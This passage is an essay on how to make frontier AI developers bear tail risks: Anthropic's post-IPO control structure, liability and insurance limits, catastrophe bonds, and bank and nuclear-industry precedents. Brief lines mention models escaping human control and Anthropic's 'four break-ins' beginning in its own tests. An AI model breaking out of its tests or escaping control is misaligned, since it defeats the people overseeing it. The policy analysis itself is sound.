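Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as telling investors that it would bring in outside evaluators whatever other companies did, but would carry out the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also told them that its business would lose to rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. Amodei announced the six-week training delay eleven days after the shares began trading, so the company has since done a little more on its own than that reading suggests.

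Anthropic could afford to pause for several months, and the main pressure against doing so comes from competitors. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand before its offering, and Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a concurrent private sale. The total, about $248 billion, is three and a half times the $70.7 billion that Anthropic had contracted to pay in the year from 30 September. Its longer-term commitments come to roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing, so a pause of several years would be much harder to afford.

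Ordinary shareholders can neither demand a pause nor prevent one. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who can:

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other directors |
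| Public shareholders | The remaining 49.9% |
| Employees, through shares with no financial value | A vote on certain limited matters |
| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company warned buyers of its shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Shareholders' lack of control need not make the company less careful. Bank shareholders before 2008 did nothing to restrain the lending that ruined them, and without control Anthropic's shareholders also can't force it to hurry.

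The trust's power is limited. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the offering, the company's charter gave other shareholders no way to overrule the trust, though the trust's own agreement was private and may have contained one. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing also denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, so they can act mainly by choosing directors.

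It is therefore unclear who would decide whether to release a valuable but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that he has seen no explicit rule giving the board that decision. OpenAI's arrangements are clearer on paper. Its chief executive normally decides, but a safety committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt a release, even when the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds.

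The founders have a lot of money at stake, but that may not be enough to protect the company. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. The heads of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers also had fortunes in their firms' shares, and both firms failed.

### Why a warning may leave the price unchanged

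Despite Anthropic's warnings, the company and some existing holders sold nearly $120 billion of stock, including extra shares for the banks that ran the sale. Investors had also bought XIV despite its blunt prospectus.

Investors may have learned nothing new from the filing, since Amodei had been giving his estimate in public long before it. They may also have taken the risk into account and still paid a high price. Suppose investors expect a company's payouts to grow by 6% a year indefinitely and want a return of 10%. They will pay 25 times next year's payout. If they also see a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that wipes the company out, they should pay only about 19.6 times, which is 22% less. But if they then raise their growth forecast from 6% to 7.1%, they will pay 25 times again, even with the risk of catastrophe included.

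An outsider who sees only the price can't tell whether investors are ignoring the danger or see it and expect faster growth. This is especially awkward for AI because the same news can raise both expected growth and the risk of catastrophe. A model that greatly speeds up research makes a developer's future profits look larger and may also make a catastrophe more likely.

Share prices cannot reflect what happens if humanity dies out, because nobody would be left to collect. Suppose a share will be worth $110 next year and a government bond $105, provided humanity survives. An investor who sees a 10% chance of extinction should put their expected values at $99 and $94.50. The share is still worth 4.8% more than the bond, as it would be without the danger, so this investor has no reason to swap one for the other. If many people believed extinction was near, they would have less reason to save,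 which might push up interest rates. Higher rates would lower the price of every company's shares, including companies that had nothing to do with AI.

### A $5 trillion disaster

Survivable disasters can affect the price only through what the owners would lose. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) observes that the prospectus presents every harm as a possible cost to Anthropic, and proposes that the company publish a second document about harms to everyone else.

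The harm from an AI catastrophe can far exceed what the developer's owners stand to lose. The Associated Press put Anthropic's value at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. If one of its models caused $5 trillion of harm, about a sixth of what the United States produces in a year, $3.25 trillion, or 65% of the loss, would fall on other people even if the owners' shares became worthless. The victims would probably bear more than that, because much of the share price reflects expected future profits. A disaster on that scale would destroy those profits, leaving less money for compensation.

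If such a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, its expected cost is $50 billion a year to society but at most $17.5 billion to the owners. A safety programme that removed the risk for $30 billion a year would be worth it for society but not for the owners. Even perfectly informed shareholders would therefore charge too little for the risk.

If Anthropic caused a catastrophe, a pension fund that owns shares in every large company would lose money on its other holdings too. It therefore has a reason to want Anthropic to be more careful than Anthropic's own share price would justify. But its votes can't outweigh the founders', and selling its Anthropic shares would do little to protect its other investments.

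### Whether developers could pay $20 billion

As recently as 2025, some developers could not have paid for a much smaller disaster. That year, Trout asked whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion claim. In September, Anthropic raised $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, so such a claim would have exceeded its entire latest funding round.

Anthropic could now pay $20 billion, which is about 8% of the cash it had on hand plus the money it kept from the share sales. xAI may now be able to pay that much too, since SpaceX owns it, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* mentions. But a parent company is not usually liable for its subsidiary's debts, so if xAI remains a separate company, its victims might have no claim on SpaceX's money.

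Google and Meta could already have paid $20 billion in damages. Google's parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion. OpenAI has raised far more than $20 billion from investors, but it has also spent heavily, and a court could collect only what it had left.

This improves incentives, because a developer with hundreds of billions of dollars has reason to prevent accidents whose damages a poorer one could not have paid. The improvement may not last, because Anthropic has promised most of its money, and more, to the suppliers of its computing power. A law could require developers to post a bond, as some oil drillers must, so that money for victims would still be there after an accident.

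Passing the test also doesn't show whether a company could cover much larger losses. Anthropic could pay a $20 billion claim from its cash, but that claim is 0.4% of the $5 trillion disaster, which Anthropic could not cover even by selling the entire company.

### What insurers will cover

Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". This is plausible because American property and liability insurers together had a little over $1 trillion of capital at the end of 2024, and they also need it to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

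Insurers have also been withdrawing from much smaller AI risks. Older business policies rarely mentioned AI, so it was unclear whether they covered it. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion, for any use of AI, in policies that protect directors and professional firms. AIG and Great American also asked regulators in 2025 to approve AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use them.

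Where insurers do offer cover, they limit it. QBE agreed to cover fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of a policy's total limit, or $2.5 million on a $100 million policy. Chubb agreed to cover some AI incidents but excluded those that hit many customers at once.

Specialist policies mainly insure the businesses that use AI. Munich Re has sold cover since 2018 for AI that performs worse than its maker promised. Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% and the customer lost money as a result. The company Trout works for has offered up to $50 million of cover for harm done by AI agents.

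The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would cover 1.5% of a $20 billion claim.

Larger policies would not automatically make developers safer. An insurer also has limited liability, so one with $10 billion of capital can lose no more than that, however large the disaster. Unless a regulator makes it hold enough capital, it could collect premiums for years against losses it couldn't cover, as AIG did with mortgage securities.

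### Bonds that pay out after a disaster

Catastrophe bonds avoid that problem by collecting the money in advance. Investors put up money, which is held in safe assets, and receive interest well above the normal rate. If a specified disaster happens, such as a hurricane of a certain strength, they lose some or all of the money, and the insurer that issued the bond uses it to pay claims. Investors held about $60 billion of these bonds at the end of 2025, nearly all of them covering natural disasters. The insurer Beazley issued the first one covering cyberattacks in January 2023, for $45 million.

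Some researchers have proposed catastrophe bonds for AI. A developer would pay investors interest, and the investors' money would go to victims if the developer's models caused a disaster above a certain size. If investors demanded less interest from developers with better safeguards, caution would save a developer money. Without that difference in interest rates, the bond would create moral hazard.

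Trading in such bonds would also produce a rough public estimate of the danger. Suppose investors want 8% a year above the safe rate. If they normally charge four times the loss they expect, they must think the disaster has about a 2% chance of happening each year. If they charge twice the expected loss, the implied chance is 4%. Investors can check the usual multiple for hurricanes against decades of storms, but they have no such record for AI. They would probably charge extra for this uncertainty, which would make the implied odds higher than their actual estimate.

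The contract would also be hard to write. Wind speed is easy to measure, but a developer and its investors could spend years in court over whether a model had caused a power failure. The catastrophe bond market is also far smaller than a $5 trillion loss, and no bond can compensate anyone for extinction.

### Whether insurers' caution is itself a price

On one reading of these exclusions, a developer that can't find insurance for its largest risks has learned that insurers consider them too great. Insurers lose income when they turn customers away and, unlike commentators, they pay if they are wrong. Before 2008, insurance on banks' debts was cheap despite the danger, but insurers are now refusing AI business at any price or capping it tightly, and even AIG has prepared to exclude it.

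The opposing case is that insurers are short of data and afraid of many claims arriving together, which would make them cautious even if the danger were modest. Imagine 1,000 businesses that each want $1 million of cover and each have a 1% chance of a claim in any year. If their accidents are independent, the insurer will face about ten claims a year, and $20 million will be enough in more than 99.8% of years. If all 1,000 businesses rely on the same AI model and would fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs $1 billion ready. Suppose it costs the insurer 8% a year to keep that money available:

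| | Independent accidents | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Money the insurer must have ready | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Yearly cost of keeping it ready | $1.6 million | $80 million |
| Total premiums needed | $11.6 million | $90 million |

The premiums are nearly eight times as high in the second case, although the chance that any one business will make a claim is the same. If the risk of a shared failure were 0.1% instead of 1%, the insurer would still need $81 million, so an outsider who saw premiums of about $90 million could easily misjudge that risk by a factor of ten.

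Insurers have reacted this way before. Many stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of September 2001 and returned once Congress agreed, in 2002, to share the largest losses. They withdrew because they did not know how often to expect such attacks and could not have afforded several at once, not because they had concluded that attacks would happen every year.

The second explanation fits the AI market better. Insurers have excluded even routine uses of chatbots, which would be odd if they were mainly worried about a model escaping human control. Chubb's exception for widespread incidents targets claims that arrive together. Insurers' caution is good evidence that AI losses could be large and simultaneous and that nobody can estimate the odds of such losses with confidence, but it is poor evidence that the odds are high. Anthropic's share price is likewise not proof that AI is safe.

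Whatever the reason, nobody sells insurance against an AI catastrophe, so a developer that halved its chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would save nothing on its premiums. An insurer that charged for this risk would inspect its customers and offer lower premiums to the careful ones. Compulsory mutual insurance, in which developers covered one another's losses, might create such an insurer.

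## Owner liability, pay rules and risk officers in banking

If insurers won't charge a company for its tail risks, a government can try to make its owners and managers bear more of the loss. Governments have tried several such corrections on banks. A correction here means a rule or institution meant to make an organisation take account of a tail risk it would otherwise neglect. The evidence is strongest for making shareholders liable for more than they invested, which the United States gave up in the 1930s. Later corrections have a weaker record, and none would fit AI developers without changes.

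### Charging shareholders twice

From 1817 until the 1930s, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a stated (par) value of $100 lost the investment and could also owe the bank's depositors and other creditors up to $100 more. Senator John Sherman, who helped design the national banking system of 1864, said the rule should keep shareholders and directors out of "hazardous operations".

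Doubling the owners' liability helps, but not always enough. In the first worked example, owners who could lose 50 expected to gain 6.26 a year from a business with a combined expected loss of 4.24. If they could lose 100, they would still expect to gain 4.76, and would still refuse the safety measure that costs 3 because it would lower that gain to 3.92. With triple liability they would accept the measure, since they would expect to gain 3.42 with it and 3.26 without it.

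Historical comparisons suggest that liability made banks more careful. Esty (1998), in *The impact of contingent liability on commercial bank risk taking*, compared banks under stricter and looser liability rules between 1900 and 1915. Banks under stricter rules held fewer risky assets and had less volatile asset and share values. They were also less likely to increase their holdings of risky assets when their net worth fell, which is when owners have little left to lose and the most reason to take risks.

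Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, used a natural experiment in New England, where new laws on married couples' property reduced what newly married bankers could lose if their banks failed. Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more, made riskier and more fraudulent loans, and put off admitting losses. They then lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873–1878. The effects were strongest among bankers whose liability had fallen most. A manager's wedding date probably has little to do with the kind of bank he runs, so this is better evidence than a comparison between states that chose different rules.

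Studies disagree about the effect of double liability in severe crises. Grossman (2001), in *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking*, concluded that double liability reduced risk-taking but did not guarantee stability when distress was widespread. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues (2021), in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, point out that in Grossman's state-level figures, states with single liability (ordinary limited liability) had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises, especially in 1930.

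Their own study of the Great Depression found the opposite. It compared about 4,200 banks of similar size in neighbouring states, six with single liability and six with double. Single-liability banks had a 29% higher rate of serious trouble. They were 20% more likely to suspend business permanently and 69% more likely to be taken over by another bank, a common fate for failing banks at the time.

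This is the better evidence about crises, because differences between whole states can reflect a local slump rather than liability. Aldunate and colleagues' result also held when they checked it against national banks, which had double liability in every state. They acknowledge that the wider literature is mixed. Mitchener found no significant effect in county-level data for 1929–1933, and Calomiris and Wilson found that limited liability was associated with less volatile assets among about 40 New York City banks.

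Double liability must have saved banks by changing how people behaved, because shareholders paid only after a bank had failed. In 1928 single-liability banks had no more debt and no less cash than double-liability banks, so they may have made riskier loans or gambled more after their first losses. Depositors may also have contributed to the difference, since they withdrew more from single-liability banks. Some researchers think these depositors watched their banks more closely because they had more to lose. Aldunate and colleagues think they withdrew more simply because the banks were in worse condition.

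The United States nevertheless dropped double liability soon after 1933. Many shareholders who had played no part in running their banks had received demands for payment when they were already in financial trouble. Deposit insurance and closer government supervision also seemed to make the rule unnecessary. But insured depositors have little reason to watch their bank, so replacing double liability with deposit insurance gave both shareholders and depositors less reason to limit risk-taking.

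### Deferred pay and clawbacks

After 2008, governments concentrated on managers' pay. A bank that defers a bonus can cancel it if the profits behind it disappear, and a clawback lets the bank demand back money it has already paid. *Sanctioning Negligent Bankers* (Logue, Thomas and Zhang, 2026) cites studies in which companies that voluntarily adopted clawbacks took less risk, and those with stricter clawbacks managed risk better. However, cautious companies may be more likely to adopt clawbacks. Companies also rarely use them, because executives dislike them and boards want to keep their executives.

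The official American rules are narrow. A 2002 law lets the securities regulator reclaim up to a year of a chief executive's or finance chief's incentive pay if misconduct has led the company to correct its accounts. A newer rule covers three years of pay and applies automatically, but again only when the accounts are corrected. Under either rule, an executive who honestly reports a reckless bet can keep the bonus. In 2010 Congress told regulators to restrict pay that encourages inappropriate risks at financial institutions, but they had not done so by early 2026.

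Delaying pay achieves little by itself, as Noe and Young showed with their gambling trader. Becht, Bolton and Roell (2026) go further in *Bank Governance* and argue that the post-2008 reforms made banks more dangerous. Pay in shares aligns managers' interests with those of shareholders, who gain from risk-shifting, and deferring that pay for longer changes only when managers receive it.

In one example, a bank has assets of 30 and owes 30, so its shareholders have no equity to lose. It could spend 10 on a project with a 10% chance of returning 80 and a 90% chance of returning nothing. If the project succeeds, the bank will have 100, and shareholders will keep 70 after paying the creditors. If it fails, the creditors will lose 10. On average, shareholders therefore gain 7 and creditors lose 9. A manager who holds shares will want the project whether the shares can be sold tomorrow or in five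 years.

Some evidence supports this view of shareholders. Around the time of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, American savings institutions without shareholders took significantly less risk than those with shareholders. When regulators restricted large banks' payments to shareholders in 2020, the banks' shares lost value and their debt gained value. Both changes reversed when the restrictions eased. But Peydró and colleagues found that fragile Italian banks reduced their risks in crises.

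### What happened at Credit Suisse

The main example in *Bank Governance* is Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that issued XIV. A 2013 referendum had given Swiss shareholders binding votes on executive pay. After the bank lost money in 2015 and 2016, opposition to its pay report reached 40%. The board responded by requiring the chief executive to own more shares and deferring pay for longer. It also began judging executives by measures of shareholders' returns instead of the bank's capital strength. Opposition then fell below 20%.

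In 2021 Credit Suisse lost about $5 billion through its dealings with Archegos, a firm that invested one person's fortune. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, found that the bank had overruled or ignored risk officers who raised concerns. Depositors began leaving in large numbers in late 2022, and in March 2023 the Swiss government arranged for a rival, UBS, to take over the bank.

Credit Suisse shows that a bank can follow the recommended pay rules and still fail, but it is weaker evidence that the rules caused the failure. Over ten years, the bank paid 33 billion Swiss francs in bonuses and other variable pay while losing 2.1 billion overall. FINMA found that performance had only a secondary effect on the amount, so pay did not tie managers' interests closely to shareholders'. Shareholders lost most of their money, and until late 2022 the bank's shares mostly moved in line with those of other European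 banks. This fits mistaken belief at least as well as a deliberate gamble with creditors' money.

Some bank supervisors also defend the reforms. They say the rules gave them useful ways to intervene, and that independent directors have sometimes added measures of risk to executives' pay formulas. Becht and colleagues accept that this has happened but think it depended on the individuals involved.

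One proposal is to pay executives partly in bonds that lose their value when a bank gets into serious trouble. Holders of such bonds lost all of their $17 billion when UBS took over Credit Suisse, although shareholders still received something. A manager who held these bonds would have reason to oppose a gamble that could ruin the bank, because the bonds would pay no more if it succeeded and less if it failed. Bonds are therefore better than shares at restraining managers who know the odds, but they would have less effect on managers who think their bank is safe, as most bank chiefs apparently did before 2008.

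### Fines for negligent executives

Logue and colleagues propose fining bank executives whose negligence substantially increased the chance of a collapse, if the bank then failed or needed a government rescue. Emergency help for the whole banking system would not count as a rescue. The fine would apply at every American bank, including the roughly 86% without publicly traded shares.

The starting point for the fine would be five years' total pay, including shares and benefits such as housing and private jets. Gross negligence or crime would triple it. Executives could not avoid the fine by retiring before the collapse, and nobody could buy insurance against it.

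The ban on insurance addresses a weakness in the current system. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which protects depositors, can already sue the executives and directors of failed banks for gross negligence. It has reached nearly 1,000 settlements over bank failures since 2008. But it mostly pursues money that insurers will pay, so executives face little personal financial risk from these suits.

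Logue and colleagues reject automatic liability because few qualified people would run a bank if they could lose five years' pay over a failure they could not have prevented. Under a negligence rule, as in Shavell's analysis, anyone who takes proper care does not face that loss. Their examples of carelessness come from Silicon Valley Bank, which also failed in March 2023: removing protection against rising interest rates while rates were rising, and repeatedly ignoring warnings from risk managers.

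An executive who earns $10 million a year would face a fine of $50 million. If a precaution cut the yearly chance of failure from 3% to 1%, and the fine were certain to follow a failure, the precaution would save the executive an expected $1 million a year. That could outweigh a modest bonus for taking the risk. Like other penalties, the fine would have less effect on executives who underestimate the risk.

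### Risk officers with real authority

A chief risk officer is a better answer to mistaken belief, because someone whose job is to look for possible losses may notice what others miss. Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli tested this on the 72 largest American bank holding companies in a 2013 study, which Becht and colleagues summarise. They built a risk-management index from six measures:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company
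- whether that officer had executive rank
- whether the officer was among the five highest-paid executives
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
- whether independent directors on the board's risk committee had experience in banking and finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The index weights these measures so that a single score captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. About 80% of the banks had a chief risk officer, but only 40% gave that person executive rank and 20% had one among their five highest paid. On average, risk officers earned 31% as much as their chief executives.

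Banks that scored higher on the index before the 2008 crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better results during it. The risk officer's relative pay explained more of the difference than any other part of the index, probably because it reflects the officer's power inside the bank. In normal times a bank's score made little difference, so a board that looked only at those years might decide that a powerful risk officer was a waste of money.

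Careful banks may both avoid bad loans and pay their risk officers well, so the index may partly measure existing caution. Managers can also remove a risk officer who opposes them. Lehman Brothers removed its chief risk officer in 2007, reportedly for opposing its build-up of risky investments. Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for eight months of 2022, while its exposure to rising interest rates was growing.

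Board risk committees do not guarantee safety either. In 2014 the Federal Reserve issued rules requiring the largest American banks, which it supervises, to have them. Wishnick, in *The Federal Reserve’s Risk Committee Regime*, points out that the committees at Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse failed to stop disastrous errors. Silicon Valley Bank's committee tolerated breaches of important internal controls and approved transactions that increased the danger from rising interest rates. Wishnick argues that the Federal Reserve missed its chance to give such committees an explicit duty to the public, link their members' pay to safety, and hold members liable for reckless failures.

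Recruiting more financial experts to boards would not have the same effect. Before 2008, American banks with more financial expertise among their independent directors took more risk. But German state-owned banks, whose boards included political appointees with little financial knowledge, lost three times as much as private banks in 2007–2008. Directors need both to understand the risks and to have a reason to limit them.

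### Capital requirements

Besides giving a bank a buffer against unexpected losses, capital requirements make gambling less attractive to its owners by putting more of their own money at stake. Suppose the bank in the earlier example still had some of its owners' money when it considered the same project:

| Owners' money in the bank | Owners' expected result | Creditors' expected result |
|---|---|---|
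| 0 | +7 | −9 |
| 5 | +2.5 | −4.5 |
| 10 | −2 | 0 |

The owners would turn the project down if they had more than about 7.8 at stake. Aldunate and colleagues see their findings as evidence that having more at stake changes owners' behaviour in this way, because double liability exposed shareholders to larger losses without giving banks a larger buffer. Without that buffer, double liability is also an imperfect substitute for capital. A bank that halves its capital and relies on double liability for the rest will become insolvent after half as large a fall in the value of its assets.

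Bank regulators require more capital for risky assets than for safe ones. They have to judge those risks correctly and also overcome resistance from owners. When the Italian bank UniCredit sold new shares to meet a higher capital target in January 2012, existing shareholders lost about 28% in five trading days. Most of the other European banks that were short of capital chose to shrink, sell assets or cut dividends instead. The Swiss bank PostFinance went to court over an order to hold more capital, and the regulator took about six years to win.

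Some economists, including Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, favour much higher capital requirements for banks. Becht and colleagues reply that more capital would not have fixed Credit Suisse, which met its requirements until the end and failed because customers had lost confidence in its management.

### Whether these corrections suit AI developers

Banks get most of their money from depositors and other lenders, whereas frontier developers rely mainly on shareholders. Paying AI executives in company debt would therefore protect lenders rather than the main victims of an AI catastrophe, who would be members of the public with no claim on a developer until it harms them. The suppliers to whom Anthropic has promised roughly $900 billion resemble creditors in some ways, but they profit when the company expands.

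Owner liability fits the problem better. Modern shares often have a tiny par value or none, so a new rule would have to base liability on another figure, such as the company's market value. In the earlier example, Anthropic's owners would decline a safety programme costing $30 billion a year because it was worth at most $17.5 billion to them. If the law could also charge them the company's full value of $1.75 trillion after a disaster, the programme would be worth up to $35 billion to them, and they would choose it.

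However, nobody could easily collect $1.75 trillion from pension funds and small investors after a disaster. Anthropic's public shareholders also have little control over the company, like the bank shareholders whose resentment helped end double liability. Charles Goodhart and Rosa Lastra have proposed that only insiders with influence over a bank's decisions should face extra liability. That would be fairer, but a few insiders could pay for only a tiny part of the harm from an AI catastrophe.

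Becht and colleagues would also let representatives of the people who bear the risk choose some of a bank's directors. They base this proposal on Safran, a French aerospace and defence company. The French state owns about 11% of Safran but appoints some directors and can veto certain strategic decisions. A government could seek similar rights at a frontier developer. Anthropic's trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can already choose directors, but they don't answer to the public. The losses at Germany's state-owned banks show the danger of appointing people who don't understand the business.

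Fines for negligence would be harder to apply. Logue and colleagues expect courts to judge a bank executive against others in the industry, which has thousands of banks. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, and if they all neglect the same precaution, none will stand out as negligent. A fine imposed only after a catastrophe might also come too late to collect. If executives were fined for near misses instead, they would have a strong reason to hide them.

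Pay can also affect the staff who are supposed to warn of danger. A safety researcher who holds $5 million of company shares, and expects a delayed release to lower their price by 10%, would expect to lose $500,000 if the company followed a recommendation to delay. A former investment-bank trader who now works on explainable AI argued in 2026 that paying alignment researchers partly in company shares creates a moral hazard. The shares give them a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company, but no stronger a reason than the owners have.

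Ellul and Yerramilli's findings suggest that a developer should give its head of safety high rank and high pay. Their index measures how much a risk officer earns, but not whether the pay is in cash or shares. Cash that did not depend on the share price or release dates would give a head of safety the same standing as pay in shares, without the conflict of interest.

The former trader also proposed that developers hold reserves in proportion to the risk of their models, as banks hold capital against risky assets. The suggested rates are illustrative:

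| Kind of model | Reserve, as a share of the model's revenue |
|---|---|
| Specialised, with more than 80% of its outputs formally verified | 1–3% |
| General-purpose, after standard tests and thorough outside red-teaming | 5–10% |
| Highly capable, with reasoning that nobody can verify | 20–35% or more |

A developer that earned $100 billion a year from a model of the riskiest kind might have to hold $35 billion in reserve. That would cover a $20 billion claim but only 0.7% of a $5 trillion disaster, so the reserve would matter mainly as an incentive to build safer models. The incentive is weaker than the size of the reserve suggests, because the developer would still own the money. If holding it costs 8% a year, cutting the reserve from 35% of revenue to 10% would save about $2 billion a year.

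One reader objected that banks hold capital because they pose financial risks, while the worst dangers of AI are to people's lives and livelihoods. The trader agreed that those dangers matter more but replied that policymakers can control the financial cost. This answer is reasonable because a financial penalty can discourage harm that isn't financial.

The objection that nobody has an agreed way to measure a model's risk is harder to answer. Bank regulators have long records of loan defaults, yet still misjudged mortgage securities before 2008. AI has no comparable record, and METR was not confident that even Anthropic's own methods would detect a higher risk. The trader accepts that formal proofs alone can't establish that a model is aligned, and suggests combining them with red-teaming and behavioural tests. Developers could also manipulate such a measure. A company might raise its share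 of verified outputs by having its model answer more easy questions, without making the model safer.

A reserve based on revenue would also miss models that a developer uses only internally, because those models bring in no money from customers. Anthropic's four break-ins all began in its own tests. A flat reserve for every developer above a certain size would avoid both problems and could still help pay victims, but it would require careful developers to hold as much as reckless ones.

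## Peer inspection and mutual insurance in nuclear power after Three Mile Island

Fines and reserves leave each company to choose its own precautions. After a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979, the companies that run American nuclear reactors instead set up a body to inspect one another's plants, report the results to all their chief executives and influence what each plant pays for insurance. The plants became much safer, although the federal regulator was tightening its own rules at the same time. Some researchers want frontier developers to adopt a similar system before there is an AI disaster.

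### Why the operators began to police one another

Before the accident, electricity companies paid little attention to how others ran their reactors, according to *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's 1994 study of the industry. They learned from Three Mile Island that one badly run plant could turn the public and the government against them all.

Suppose an accident would cost the company responsible $2 billion and each of 25 other companies $1 billion in lost business. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is then worth $20 million to the first company and $250 million to the others combined. If the precaution costs $100 million, the first company will refuse it unless the others apply pressure.

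A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". In December 1979 the nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill later studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies, and its *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) explains how the system worked then.

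### From the inspection to the chief executives' meeting

INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that inspection alone. The team spent two weeks studying plant data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing its report. It checked maintenance and engineering, and watched the plant's operators handle exercises in a simulator.

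INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and told them every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain the grade at the meeting. A 5 meant the plant would shut down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. Companies with better plants sometimes lent staff to those with worse ones.

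The public never saw the grades. INPO shared useful lessons with other plants without naming the plant they came from, and told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, about any serious problems it found.

The companies paid for all this, spending $99 million in 2010, or about $950,000 per reactor. The money let INPO match industry salaries and hire people who knew as much as those they inspected. But because the money came from the industry, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, asked whether the inspectors could be impartial.

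INPO established its authority at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors reported widespread safety problems from December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO found the company's response inadequate and sent more inspectors and letters, but this pressure was not enough, and the NRC eventually ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

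### Why no operator leaves

INPO membership is voluntary, but insurance makes it hard to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) explains that operators must carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. Only one company sells it, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders, so the operators bear one another's losses.

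Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) requires its customers to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) or show equivalent oversight. Its staff can see INPO's grades, and it charges the best plants less. An operator that left INPO would therefore risk losing its insurance. Without that insurance, it would break the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can revoke its licence. INPO says that every company licensed to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has remained a member throughout.

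### Who pays for a nuclear accident

A separate system covers harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to carry liability insurance and limits what they can owe. The current limits are:

| Layer of cover | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy for the site | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Charge after an accident | All operators, up to about $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
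| Surcharge, if a court finds that more may be needed | All operators, up to about $7.9 million per reactor | About $750 million |
| Further relief | Whoever Congress decides | No set amount |

The Congressional Research Service (2025) points out that the second layer makes the operators insure one another. Victims could wait years for the money, because federal rules (eCFR) limit the charge to $24.7 million per reactor a year, and operators would need about seven years to pay it in full. But the government can be fairly sure of collecting it. Operators must prove every year that they could pay, for example with a bond or a letter of credit. If one refuses to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property and suspend its licence. Regulators had no such guarantee when they tried to collect double liability from the shareholders of failed banks.

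Sharing the loss also creates moral hazard. An operator with one reactor would pay about 1% of the second layer, whether the accident happened at its own plant or at someone else's. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Price-Anderson and Nuclear Safety Good Buys (or Good Byes?)* argues that the system also distorts operators' safety spending. They will pay to prevent a meltdown, which would destroy a valuable reactor, but they have spent nothing on filters that would reduce the harm to the public once the reactor was lost.

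The cap leaves a larger gap. After a $100 billion accident, the three layers would cover about $16 billion, and victims would depend on Congress for the rest.

### What insurance did before 1979

Three Mile Island had liability insurance when its reactor melted down. Insurers had $140 million available and eventually paid about $71 million, including living expenses for families who had left the area. Congress had already added the second layer in 1975, as Trout notes. Neither layer prevented the accident or led the companies to inspect one another.

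Trout takes this as a sign that mutuals such as NEIL work better than insurers owned by outside shareholders. That may be right, but NEIL and INPO appeared only after the companies had seen a disaster and were facing a much stricter regulator. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from mutual ownership.

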